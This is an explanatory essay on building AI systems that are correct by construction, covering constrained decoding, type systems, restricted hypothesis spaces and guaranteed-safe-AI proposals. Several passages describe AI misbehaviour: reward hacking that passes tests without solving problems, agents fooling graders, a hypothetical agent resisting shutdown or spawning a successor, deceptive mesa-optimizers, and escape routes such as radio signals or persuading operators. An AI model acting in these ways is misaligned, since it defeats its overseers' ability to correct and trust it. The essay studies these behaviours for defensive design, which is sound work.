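# Correct-by-construction hypothesis spaces as an alternative to policing AI optimizers

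## What it means for outputs to be correct by construction

AI systems produce many kinds of output, such as sentences, computer programs and instructions to move money, and their designers usually want those outputs to obey certain rules. Designers can make a system *correct by construction* for a given rule, which means that every output it can produce satisfies the rule, so nobody needs to check for it later. Or they can let the system generate freely and look for violations with a test, a filter, a penalty during training or a report to a person, which is called *checking afterwards*, or policing.

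Research agendas include both approaches. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, puts "guaranteed safety by design" under the development of AI systems, and monitoring and intervention under their control after release. Checks also vary in reliability. A computer can decide with certainty whether a date has the right format, but judging whether a letter is misleading requires a *detector*, meaning a fallible judge such as a learned classifier, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or a human reviewer.

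### A payment order with three fields

Suppose a company has a language model fill in its payment orders. On each order the model writes three yes/no fields: whether the amount is large (A), whether the recipient is new (N) and whether the order is signed off (S). The company requires sign-off for any payment that is large or goes to a new recipient, which in logical notation is (A or N) → S. The three fields allow eight combinations.

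| Large amount (A) | New recipient (N) | Approved (S) | Obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | **no** |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | **no** |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | **no** |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

Five of the eight orders are valid. The company could let the model write any of the eight and then check each order against the table. To get correctness by construction, it would set up the system so that the model can write only the five valid orders.

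The *rule* is the formal condition on the three fields. The *intended meaning* is what the company actually wants, presumably that a responsible person has looked at risky payments and agreed to them. An order can satisfy the rule without fulfilling the intended meaning, because the model writes S itself and can enter "yes" even if no manager ever saw the order. Systems engineers distinguish between verification and validation. In the definitions Song and colleagues use, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Correctness by construction settles verification for one stated rule, but it doesn't settle validation.

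### Sound and complete restrictions

A restriction is *sound* if it allows only outputs in the target set, and *complete* if it allows all of them. Here the target set is the five valid orders. A system that forces S to "yes" on every order allows four combinations, all valid, so it is sound. But it is incomplete because it blocks small, unapproved payments to known recipients, which managers must now approve. A system that requires approval for large amounts but not for new recipients allows six combinations, the five valid ones and one that breaks the rule, so it is complete but unsound. Forcing S to match A is neither sound nor complete, since it allows an unapproved payment to a new recipient and blocks two valid orders.

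*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) illustrates the case of AI-written programs with three overlapping circles: the outputs the model is reasonably likely to produce, the target outputs, and the outputs the restriction permits. Outputs in all three circles are good ones that the model would write and the restriction allows. Outputs only in the model's circle are errors that the restriction blocks, as it is meant to. Outputs in the model's circle and the target but outside the restriction are good ones lost because the restriction is incomplete. Outputs in the model's circle and the restriction but outside the target are bad ones allowed because the restriction is unsound. The circle of a sound restriction lies entirely inside the target, that of a complete restriction contains the whole target, and that of a perfect restriction matches the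 target exactly.

How much an imperfect restriction matters also depends on which programs the model would write. Biagiola and colleagues give the example of a model that must write Java 8, an old version of the Java programming language, under a restriction that permits anything in the newer Java 25. The restriction is complete, because Java 25 accepts Java 8 programs, but unsound, because it also permits features that a Java 8 compiler will reject. A model that has only seen Java 8 will not write those features, so the gap does no harm. If the target is instead Java 25 and the restriction permits only Java 8, the restriction is sound but incomplete. The same model would not use the excluded features anyway, so this is also harmless.

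A restriction that is both sound and complete is usually unachievable for programming languages with complex type systems. Biagiola and colleagues advise designers to put soundness first, because the guarantee depends on it, and then to reduce incompleteness. Soundness and completeness are relative to a target, which needs to be stated each time. A restriction to the five valid payment orders is sound and complete with respect to the rule, but unsound with respect to the intended meaning if the model can write "yes" in S without anybody's approval.

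### Origins in software engineering

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1960s, researchers who worried about faulty programs mostly framed the problem as proving that a finished program matched a description of what it should do. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness*, Dijkstra (1968) instead proposed controlling how programmers produce the program, so that it is correct "a priori".

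Dijkstra's example was a buffer that one process puts items into and another takes items out of, where nothing must ever be taken from an empty buffer. He let n be the number of items in the buffer, so the requirement became n ≥ 0. Adding an item raises n, so it cannot break the requirement. Removing an item lowers n and breaks the requirement only when n is 0, so the program is safe if removal has to wait until n is at least 1. Dijkstra wrote the program around this condition. His evidence that the method worked on large problems was his own group's experience building a complete operating system with it, though he added that deriving a program still takes mathematical invention. He also suspected that many debugging aids of the day existed to compensate for a poor way of programming.

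Later programmers handed part of this work to *type systems*. A type declares which values a piece of data may take, and the compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects code that violates that declaration. The programmer Yaron Minsky's slogan for this use of types is "make illegal states unrepresentable". The F# for Fun and Profit tutorial *Designing with types* applies it to an address book in which every contact must have an email address or a postal address. Making both fields optional would allow a contact with neither. A type with three cases (email only, post only, and both) gives the programmer no way to write such a contact.

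The same method works for the payment order. We can define an order as either *approved* or *unapproved*. An approved order carries the two yes/no fields A and N, while an unapproved order carries neither, because it must be small and go to a known recipient. The approved case has four possible values and the unapproved case has one, so this definition allows only the five valid orders.

Such constructions take some cleverness, and they can be flawed even when every item they produce is valid. Wayne's *Constructive vs Predicative Data* contrasts building only valid items with defining a larger universe and testing its members, using the example of generating two-digit numbers that contain a nine. Picking a number from 90 to 99 always gives a valid result but can reach only 10 of the 18 that qualify. Picking any two-digit number and changing one of its digits to nine can reach all 18, but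 produces some far more often than others. Wayne also points out that programs often have to hold data that is temporarily undesirable but not wrong. A large payment waiting for a manager's signature is one example. The company has to store it, but the five-value type has no place for it, so the designer must add a separate type for drafts or go back to a validity check. Wayne expects most real data to mix the two approaches, which seems right.

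AI-written code has revived interest in correctness by construction. Minsky's firm, the trading company Jane Street, reported in 2026 that coding agents benefit a great deal from guarantees that hold for every run of a program, whereas tests cover only some runs. The firm had long thought full formal proof too expensive for most of its software, but it is now building a team for it. It concedes that its own language has features that let a programmer override the types, so the guarantee holds only if programmers don't use them.

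*Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) makes a similar case for data pipelines, the programs that move and combine a company's records. Suppose one table lists revenue by customer, sales channel and date, and another lists units sold by customer, product and date. A query that joins them on customer and date pairs every channel with every product, which repeats rows and inflates both totals. The query runs without an error, and a test on a small sample with one channel and one product gives the right answer. Karayannidis proposes building pipelines from typed operations that cannot express such a mismatch. The guarantee covers only the stated specification, not requirements that someone forgot to state. He is still comparing these pipelines with ones built in the ordinary way, so the size of the practical benefit is unknown.

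### Generation and optimization

A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or a fragment of one. At every step it takes the text so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and this repeats until the procedure picks a special end marker or the output reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities at each step. On a payment order the model might write A, then N, then S. After "yes" for A, a well-trained model may give "no" for S a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, but the usual formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Training can therefore make a violation rarer but not impossible. *Constrained decoding* rules violations out with a *mask*, which blocks every token at each step that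 cannot lead to a valid output.

Rare violations matter more when an *optimizer* is involved. An optimizer is any process that searches among candidates for those that score highest, such as training, an agent's planning, or generating many drafts and keeping the best. Suppose one draft order in a hundred breaks the payment rule, and the company generates 100 independent drafts and keeps the one that would settle fastest. The chance that at least one draft breaks the rule is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Skipping approval saves time, so the selection will tend to favour that draft. An optimizer can also exploit flaws in the score itself. Song and colleagues describe a documented case in which an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Removing invalid orders from the search eliminates the 63%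 risk, but it doesn't stop the optimizer from selecting a fast order with an unearned "yes" in S.

### Output space and hypothesis space

The *output space* of a system is the set of outputs it can produce. For the payment order, it has eight members when unrestricted and five when restricted. The *hypothesis space* is the set of input-to-output functions from which learning selects one. Here, each function takes a payment request and returns an order. If there are only ten possible requests, there are 8¹⁰ such functions, a little over a billion. Of these, 5¹⁰ obey the rule on every request, which is fewer than ten million, or under 1%.

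Masking a trained model restricts only its outputs, because training has already selected a function from the full billion without regard to the mask. If the architecture satisfies the rule at every setting of its parameters, the hypothesis space contains no rule-breaking functions for training to select. For payment orders, the simplest such architecture would pick one of five options, one for each valid order, instead of giving three separate yes/no answers. For larger rules, *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a final network layer built from circuits that give probability only to solutions of a logical formula.

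Numerical outputs can also be made correct by construction. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles rules that consist of linear inequalities, which may change with the input. An ordinary network proposes an output, which passes unchanged if it satisfies every inequality. Otherwise, a final layer computes a set of candidate points on the boundaries of the permitted region, discards any that still break an inequality, and returns the one nearest to the proposal. Zhao and colleagues prove that the result always obeys the rule, provided that some valid output exists for each input and the inequalities vary continuously with it. They also prove that the restricted network can approximate any rule-obeying function that the unrestricted one could. The restriction therefore removes the functions that break the rule and, up to approximation, no others, which is the hypothesis-space counterpart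 of completeness. Such guarantees can fail when their conditions are not met. An earlier method, HardNet, assumes that the inequalities are independent of one another, and Zhao and colleagues show that when they are not, its correction can land outside the permitted region.

Restricting a system's outputs also restricts its hypothesis space. Write f for the function that a model computes at some setting of its parameters, and P for the step that turns any proposal into a valid output. The whole system computes P(f(x)), and varying the parameters gives a set of combined functions that all obey the rule. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) defines HardNet's class of functions this way, as every network in some base class followed by the projection P. A language model with an output mask also fits the description, with P acting on the probabilities at each step.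 The model and mask together therefore form a restricted hypothesis space, whether the mask was added before or after training. The timing does affect which function learning picks. Training with P in place scores the combined function, while training without it picks the f that scores best alone, which may not give the best combination once P is applied.

Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tried both with the same P in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*. To models that generate artificial tables of data, they added a layer that goes through the columns in order and moves any value that breaks the rules to the nearest permitted one. If the first number must be at least as large as the second and the second must exceed 5, the layer turns the pair (7, 3) into (7, 5.1). On one dataset, all five models they tested broke the rules in more than 95% of their samples. The layer reduced violations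 to zero, both when it was used during training and when it was added to a finished model as a guardrail. Training with the layer improved the quality of the data by up to 6.5%, and the guardrail also brought some improvement. A practical advantage of the guardrail is that it works on models whose internals the user cannot change.

*Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer to rules with "or" and "if … then", the form the payment rule takes. Without the layer, more than half of the samples were invalid in 13 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, and in five of those every sample was invalid. Discarding invalid samples and trying again is impractical at such rates. However, these were small models of tabular data, so their violation rates are weak evidence of how often a large language model would break such rules.

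A system can also restrict the output space and assume nothing about the hypotheses. For its proof, *Containment Verification* (2026) models the AI as a procedure with an empty body that may return any value of a declared type. The proof is about the software between the AI and the outside world, and it must hold for all of those values. According to *Containment Verification*, methods that act on the AI's learned behaviour cannot give a guarantee this strong, because each depends on some property of what the AI has learned. If the declared type is the five-value payment order, the software behind it never receives a large unapproved payment, however badly the model was trained.

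## The argument for removing bad options instead of guarding against them

The case for building restrictions in is partly about reliability, since detectors sometimes miss violations. It also rests on a claim about design: engineers shouldn't build a process that looks for harmful options and then try to stop it from succeeding. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, turns this into a rule for advanced AI: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

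If designers don't want an AI to use the internet, Arbital recommends that they first ask how to build one that would do nothing online even if it had access. They should still disconnect its computers as a backup. Nuclear power plants have containment shells in case the core melts down, but engineers still design the core not to melt down. If the AI does try to get online, its designers should treat the attempt as proof that one of their assumptions was wrong, and find out which.

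Arbital gives two reasons for the principle. First, everything an AI computes follows from code that people chose to run, so if it searches for ways around them, they started that search. The search wastes computing power even if it finds nothing, like a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Second, a block works only against strategies its designers have thought of. A disconnected AI might produce radio signals through the pattern of its memory accesses, or persuade an operator to connect it. People have already thought of these two strategies, so the ones they have missed are a greater worry.

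Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts safety measures by what they do to the search. Take an AI agent that pays a company's bills:

- *Directing* gives the agent the right aim, which here is to pay only what a manager has really agreed to. The agent can then consider any payment, because nobody minds if its search succeeds.
- *Limiting* keeps the agent from thinking or acting in areas where its aims aren't yet trustworthy. The company might keep payments to new recipients out of its planning altogether.
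- *Opposing* lets the agent look for ways to make a bad payment and tries to make the attempt fail, for example with a filter on its orders.

Arbital recommends designing as if every opposing measure were missing or had failed, and adding those measures afterwards.

### Optimizing against a grader

Some alignment researchers have applied this principle to a common design in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* scores them. Suppose the company gives its agent the goal of writing orders that score highly with a model trained to predict an auditor's approval. Sound payments are now only a means to a high score. A weak agent will still mostly write honest orders, because they are the easiest way to score well. A more capable agent may discover that the grader gives almost full marks to any order that mentions an urgent instruction from the finance director. One part of the system is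 then trying to fool the grader while another part tries not to be fooled, so the two work against each other, as in the example of the toaster and the refrigerator.

This objection concerns what the agent aims at when it makes decisions. It doesn't apply to every use of scores in training, since a network trained with scores need not end up pursuing them. The problem can arise without the agent breaking into the computer that runs the grader. Even if the grader is a formula that the agent applies to plans in its own reasoning, the agent can still look for plans that the formula overrates.

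Choosing the candidate with the highest score tends to select one that the grader has overrated, even when nobody is trying to exploit the grader's errors. A candidate's score is s = v + e, where v is its true value and e is the grader's error. If the errors average zero, scores are right on average across all candidates, but the highest-scoring candidate tends to have both a high v and a high e, so its score is usually too high. This is called the *optimizer's curse*. The table shows its size when v and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

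| Candidates considered | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, but so does the winner's true value, so a wider search is still worthwhile in this mild case. Halving every score corrects the overestimate here, because the best estimate of v given s is s times the variance of v divided by the sum of the two variances, which are equal in this case.

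The correction works only if the assumptions about the errors are right. If a few unusual orders make the grader return a score of 1,000, a wide search will probably find one, and halving its score to 500 still leaves it in first place, whatever its true value. An agent that understands the grader doesn't need a wide search, because it can work out which orders the grader overrates and write one. The curse is therefore a much greater concern with a capable optimizer than with someone comparing three job offers.

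A grader that gives 1 to a few plans the designers listed by hand and 0 to everything else avoids the problem, because it has no errors to find. A space of five valid payment orders gives the same protection against breaking the rule. This protection isn't available when people want plans they couldn't have written down themselves, which is usually why they are using a capable AI.

Those who make the argument want designers to build an agent that cares directly about sound payments instead. Critics reply that in practice this aim comes from training on people's judgements, which contain errors too. If trainers reward orders that merely look approved, the agent may come to value that appearance and pursue it just as hard. Having the agent consider only two or three plans doesn't help much either, because some process must already have picked those few out of a huge number. Critics also see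 an advantage in graders, because designers can change a grader later, whereas values are harder to replace once the agent has them.

The two kinds of agent treat mistakes differently. An agent that wants sound payments may misjudge an order, but it has no reason to look for orders that would fool it and good reason to avoid them, whereas an agent that wants high scores deliberately looks for orders that would fool its grader. The grader design also faces the difficulties of training, because someone must build the grader and then train the agent to pursue its scores. Critics accept much of this for the agent alone, but not for the agent and its designers together, because an agent with slightly wrong values will still choose plans that it rates highly and people rate badly.

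The answer shows that grader designs add a problem, but not that the right aims are easy to instil, and the dispute has so far relied on thought experiments. Its diagnosis is the part that is useful for correctness by construction. An exact rule leaves an optimizer no grading errors to exploit with respect to that rule, but the optimizer can exploit any gap between the rule and its intended meaning in the same way.

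### Whether a mask limits or opposes

Limiting, in Arbital's sense, covers an AI's thinking as well as its actions. Constrained decoding doesn't meet that definition because its mask removes options only from the output. Suppose the payment agent first plans how to get a payment out fast and then writes the order through a mask. It may have settled on a large unapproved payment, in which case the mask opposes its plan, and does so only when the agent reaches the last field.

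Designers can also build the restriction into planning, so that the agent generates only valid orders. The agent then never searches through invalid orders, so the measure counts as limiting for this rule. Restricting the hypothesis space likewise keeps training from searching through the excluded functions, although the selected function may still run searches of its own.

When a mask does oppose the agent's search, it avoids the main weakness that Arbital identifies in opposing measures. Designers of a network filter have to anticipate escape routes, but a mask lists what the agent may write, so even a cleverer search can't get output through it that breaks the stated rule. The guarantee doesn't cover outputs that bypass the mask, such as radio signals from the hardware. Many violations are also not attempts to evade the rule. For example, a language model may omit a field by mistake, and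 a mask corrects this.

Arbital concedes that keeping unwanted searches out of an agent's thinking is much harder than keeping invalid text out of its output. Its example is a shutdown button. An agent sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it after being switched off, so preventing shutdown helps it reach its goal, as it would for almost any goal. If the designers reward the agent for the button's existence, it has a reason to keep the button and stop people from pressing it. If they add that it should welcome a press whenever the operators want one, it has a reason to make sure the operators never want one. If the designers require it to shut down after a press, it has a reason to build a second agent to finish the job.

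The designers would struggle to keep the button out of the agent's thinking altogether, because the button really exists and an agent that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to discover it. More generally, a broad search for ways to fetch coffee includes, by default, a search for ways to avoid being stopped. Arbital therefore calls implementing its principle a major open problem, and so far offers no method for doing it.

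### Optimizers inside the hypothesis space

The same difficulty arises in learning. Even when every function in a hypothesis space obeys the rule, the programs that compute those functions may pursue goals of their own. Alignment researchers call a program a *mesa-optimizer* if a search process such as training found it and it also carries out a search itself. Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives a short argument for concern. A rich hypothesis space contains some mesa-optimizers with harmful goals, even if they are a tiny share of it. Training is a powerful search that narrows the space to the few hypotheses with very good scores. Some harmful mesa-optimizers will be among them, because they behave well in training and pursue other ends only after release, so training has some chance of selecting one.

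Demski thinks the core problem is that nobody has a strong argument that that chance is low. The argument doesn't require it to be high. Preferring simple hypotheses may not help, even if goals and planning normally take extra code. A model that predicts human writing already has to represent people's goals and plans, so a harmful optimizer could reuse that machinery with little extra code. A short insertion might also turn any harmless program into a harmful one.

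Preferring fast programs doesn't clearly help either. A lookup table is fast, but one with an entry for every possible input grows exponentially with the length of the input. So designers who ask for the smallest circuit that does a job should expect a clever algorithm rather than a table. Demski also considers a combined measure, which adds one bit to a program's length for every doubling of its running time. A program that has to run for years anyway, such as one that controls air traffic, could spread a harmful computation over those years with almost no increase in this measure.

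One proposal doesn't require identifying the harmful hypotheses. The system keeps, say, the 100 best hypotheses and answers only when they all agree; otherwise it asks for more feedback. If at least one of the 100 is harmless and as accurate as any of the others, the harmful ones can prevent an answer but can't determine what it is. Demski sees drawbacks in this method too, and the assumption that the 100 include such a hypothesis still needs to be justified.

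This matters more for a correct-by-construction system when its hypothesis space is large. With ten possible payment requests, a function is a table of ten orders, which an auditor can read in full. Whatever computation produced the table, its orders can do only what those ten entries specify. A language model's table is too large for anyone to read. The guarantee for the stated rule still holds, but designers can't infer that the selected function is harmless in ways the rule doesn't cover.

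### Guarantees relative to a world model

If designers can't tell what a trained model contains, they can try to prove something about its effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme for doing this with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

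The payment rule needs no world model because it concerns only the fields of the order. Verifying that money almost never reaches a fraudster would require a model of how fraudsters behave and how often managers miss them. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, but people mostly care about outcomes.

The case for the programme rests largely on the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles without human intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within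 the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

They rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through simulators nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to check. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give strong guarantees. The lowest of these covers a known share of the possible cases in finite time, while the other two give a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure.

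Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000 and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

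Optimization puts the same pressure on the specification as on a grader. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well until a strong optimizer targets it, so a specification may have to be very accurate. They also require that an AI can fully satisfy it, because a score with no upper limit always rewards further optimization. A limit helps, but a bad plan may also get the maximum score.

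The programme is not purely a limiting measure in Arbital's terms, because Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers make the AI. A verifier may just be rejecting the proposals of an unrestricted search. Dalrymple's own earlier plan, *A list of core AI safety problems*, would let a very capable AI search inside a secured computer system and release only plans with a proof of safety. He argued that such an AI would be under no pressure to fool people, because it would not be optimizing for their approval. A commenter doubted that anyone could check models that large. Dalrymple answered that valid bounds are possible in finite time, but that they might be too loose to justify releasing a plan, which would make the system useless rather than dangerous.

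### Where the programme stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be released only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

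The programme has since given up part of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled its machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have the necessary skills without special funding. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from that strand to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

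The programme now focuses on helping AI agents produce software and hardware with machine-checked proofs, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. This is narrower than a guarantee about an AI's effects on the world, but the tools are directly relevant to the problem with graders. Dalrymple pointed out that a small trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The checker can't verify that people chose the right theorem to prove, though, and Ammann expects people to shift their attention to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving.

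Dalrymple himself has moved towards what Arbital would call directing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. In *Dialogue*, a written debate, he argues that the leading language models have come to grasp what it means to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. If he is right, instilling good aims may be easier than proponents of the non-adversarial argument assumed. Transformer disputes this optimism and considers some of the biggest alignment problems far from solved.

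## How grammars and types make invalid text unreachable

Keeping an AI's text within a fixed format is routine engineering, though researchers still disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good aims. Programs that use a language model often need its output in JSON, a notation that writes a record as named fields between curly brackets. The developer describes the permitted fields and values in a *schema*, from which a constraint engine computes which tokens to block at each step of generation.

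Training alone doesn't make a model fully reliable at following a schema. When OpenAI added Structured Outputs to its API in 2024, it also trained its newest model to follow complicated schemas. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), the trained model matched the schema 93% of the time on the company's benchmark, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%.

### The masking algorithm

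For every token the model writes, the engine and the sampling procedure go through the same steps:

1. The engine keeps track of the *state* that the text so far has reached, meaning its position in the schema and whatever earlier choices still matter.
2. It finds the tokens that can come next. A token qualifies if at least one continuation after it would complete a valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
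4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. This is called renormalizing.
5. The sampling procedure picks a token, and the engine updates the state.

Write h for the prompt and the text so far, p(t | h) for the model's probability of token t, and V(h) for the set of valid next tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the masked probability as

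q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if t is in V(h), and 0 otherwise.

The *valid mass* α(h) is the total probability that the unrestricted model gives to valid next tokens, which is the sum of p(t | h) over all tokens in V(h). Suppose only "yes" and "no" are valid, and the model gives "yes" 0.54, "no" 0.36 and everything else 0.10. The valid mass is 0.90, so masking raises "yes" to 0.60 and "no" to 0.40. Their ratio stays the same at this step, but over many steps masking can distort the probabilities of whole outputs.

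### The payment order as JSON

In JSON, an approved order for a large payment to a known recipient is `{"A":"yes","N":"no","S":"yes"}`. The engine can enforce the payment rule with a *finite automaton*, which has a fixed number of states and a table showing which characters lead from one state to another. The text may end only in an *accepting* state. Besides its position in the text, this automaton has to record only whether A or N was "yes".

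| Text so far | What the mask allows next |
|---|---|
| `{"A":"` | yes or no |
| `{"A":"yes","N":"` | yes or no |
| `{"A":"no","N":"` | yes or no |
| `{"A":"yes","N":"no","S":"` | yes |
| `{"A":"no","N":"yes","S":"` | yes |
| `{"A":"yes","N":"yes","S":"` | yes |
| `{"A":"no","N":"no","S":"` | yes or no |
| A complete order with its closing bracket | the end marker |

The schema fixes every bracket, quotation mark and field name between these choices. Suppose the model has written "yes" for A and "no" for N, and for S it now gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and "yes" 0.04. The mask removes "no", so "yes" becomes certain, even if no manager approved the payment.

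The order of the fields matters too. If S came first, the mask would allow either value there, but a "no" would force both A and N to be "no". The model could then record a large payment to a new recipient as a small one to a known recipient. The same five combinations of values are reachable either way, but the mask changes different fields. It is safer to put the facts first and the decision that depends on them last. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, says that fields will be output in the order the schema lists them, so developers can control this.

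### Preparing the masks in advance

Finding the valid tokens is the slow part. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, has 50,257 tokens and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, and a simple engine tests all of them at every step. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes how the software library Outlines avoids this repeated testing. Before generation starts, the library runs each token through the automaton from every state that accepts the token's first character. If the automaton can read the whole token, the library adds the token to that starting state's list. During generation, the engine looks up the list for the current state, which on average takes the same time however large the vocabulary is.

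"Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models" gives the example of an automaton for decimal numbers with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain valid. If it writes "1" instead, every token except "A" remains valid.

A finite automaton can't handle nesting of unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for every additional open bracket. OpenAI gives the example of a web page built from components that may contain further components. A *context-free grammar* can describe such a page, because its rules may refer to one another and to themselves. To follow the grammar, the engine uses a *pushdown automaton*, which is a finite automaton with a stack. When one rule refers to another, the engine puts its current place on the stack and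 starts on the inner rule. When the inner rule is complete, the engine takes that place off the stack and continues from it.

Sometimes the text so far fits more than one reading of the grammar. If a developer writes the payment rule as a choice between approved and unapproved orders, an order that starts with "no" for A could still be either kind. The engine therefore keeps a stack for each reading and allows any token that fits at least one reading.

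Another difficulty is that tokens don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. Willard and Louf give the example of a short Python function, `def foo(): pass`, which a model might write as the tokens "d", "ef", "f", "oo(", "):", " " and "pass". After "def f", an ordinary parser would read "f" as the complete name of the function. But the token "oo(" finishes the name "foo" and also opens the brackets. An engine would wrongly block this token if it checked only whether the token continues the name, and checking only the start of a token could let through one whose second half breaks the grammar.

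Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) point out in *XGrammar* that Outlines checked only the most recent symbol when applying a grammar, which could lead to wrong decisions about tokens that span several symbols. Their engine, XGrammar, processes text byte by byte, so it can also handle tokens that end partway through a character.

The lists that Outlines prepares don't carry over directly to a stack, because a stack can grow without limit and no one can prepare a list for every possible stack. Dong and colleagues found that the top of the stack is usually enough to decide whether a token is valid. This is true when the token stays within the current rule or opens a new rule inside it. The engine needs the rest of the stack only when a token finishes the current rule and continues into the text around it. For example, the token `"]` closes a string and then a list, so it is valid only if the string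 is inside a list.

With the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1, XGrammar needs the whole stack to check only 1,134 of the roughly 128,000 tokens, and it checks the rest in advance. Working out which characters can follow each rule reduces the 1,134 to 120. In the developers' test, a basic pushdown automaton took 65.8 milliseconds to produce a mask, while the finished engine took 0.018. Most of the gain came from preparing masks in advance, which alone cut the time from 38.3 milliseconds to 0.154.

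The computation needed depends on the grammar as well as the engine. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) note in *GrammarRL* that an engine can find the valid tokens in polynomial time for any context-free grammar. For deterministic grammars, where the parser never has to follow several readings at once, the total time grows in proportion to the length of the text. When a grammar allows many competing readings, the number of states in a pushdown automaton can grow exponentially. *XGrammar-2* (2026) therefore replaces the automaton with Earley parsing, which stores the competing readings together instead of giving each its own stack.

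### Types

A context-free grammar can check that a program has its brackets in the right places, but in general it can't check that the program declares each variable before using it, or that a function receives the kind of value it expects. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on short tasks in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type declarations. On average, 94% of the compilation errors came from failing type checks like these, and only 6% were syntax errors.

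Constrained decoding requires an incremental type checker, which determines whether an unfinished program can still become a well-typed one. An ordinary type checker can't be used for masking because it only checks finished programs. Mündler and colleagues built an incremental checker that reads the program character by character and tracks its place in the grammar, the declared variables and their types, and the type of value that the current function must return.

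In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects a string, but `num` is a number. Closing the bracket now would cause a type error, so the checker looks for a way to get from a number to a string. It searches a graph in which types are nodes and operations are edges. Every number has an operation `toString`, which returns a string, so `parseInt(num.toString())` is well-typed and the mask allows the model to continue with `.toString`. If there were no path from the type of `num` to a string, the checker would have had to block `num` itself. A checker that blocked only text that was already wrong would have allowed `num` and left the model with no valid way to continue.

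The search through types could go on forever, because a program can build ever more complicated types, such as functions that return functions that return functions. To make sure that the search ends, the checker generally ignores types more complex than both the starting type and the goal type. The restriction is sound, because a well-typed continuation exists whenever the search finds a route, but it is incomplete, because the search sometimes stops too early and the checker blocks a valid program. Mündler and colleagues also require some type declarations that TypeScript leaves optional, because models often make mistakes without them.

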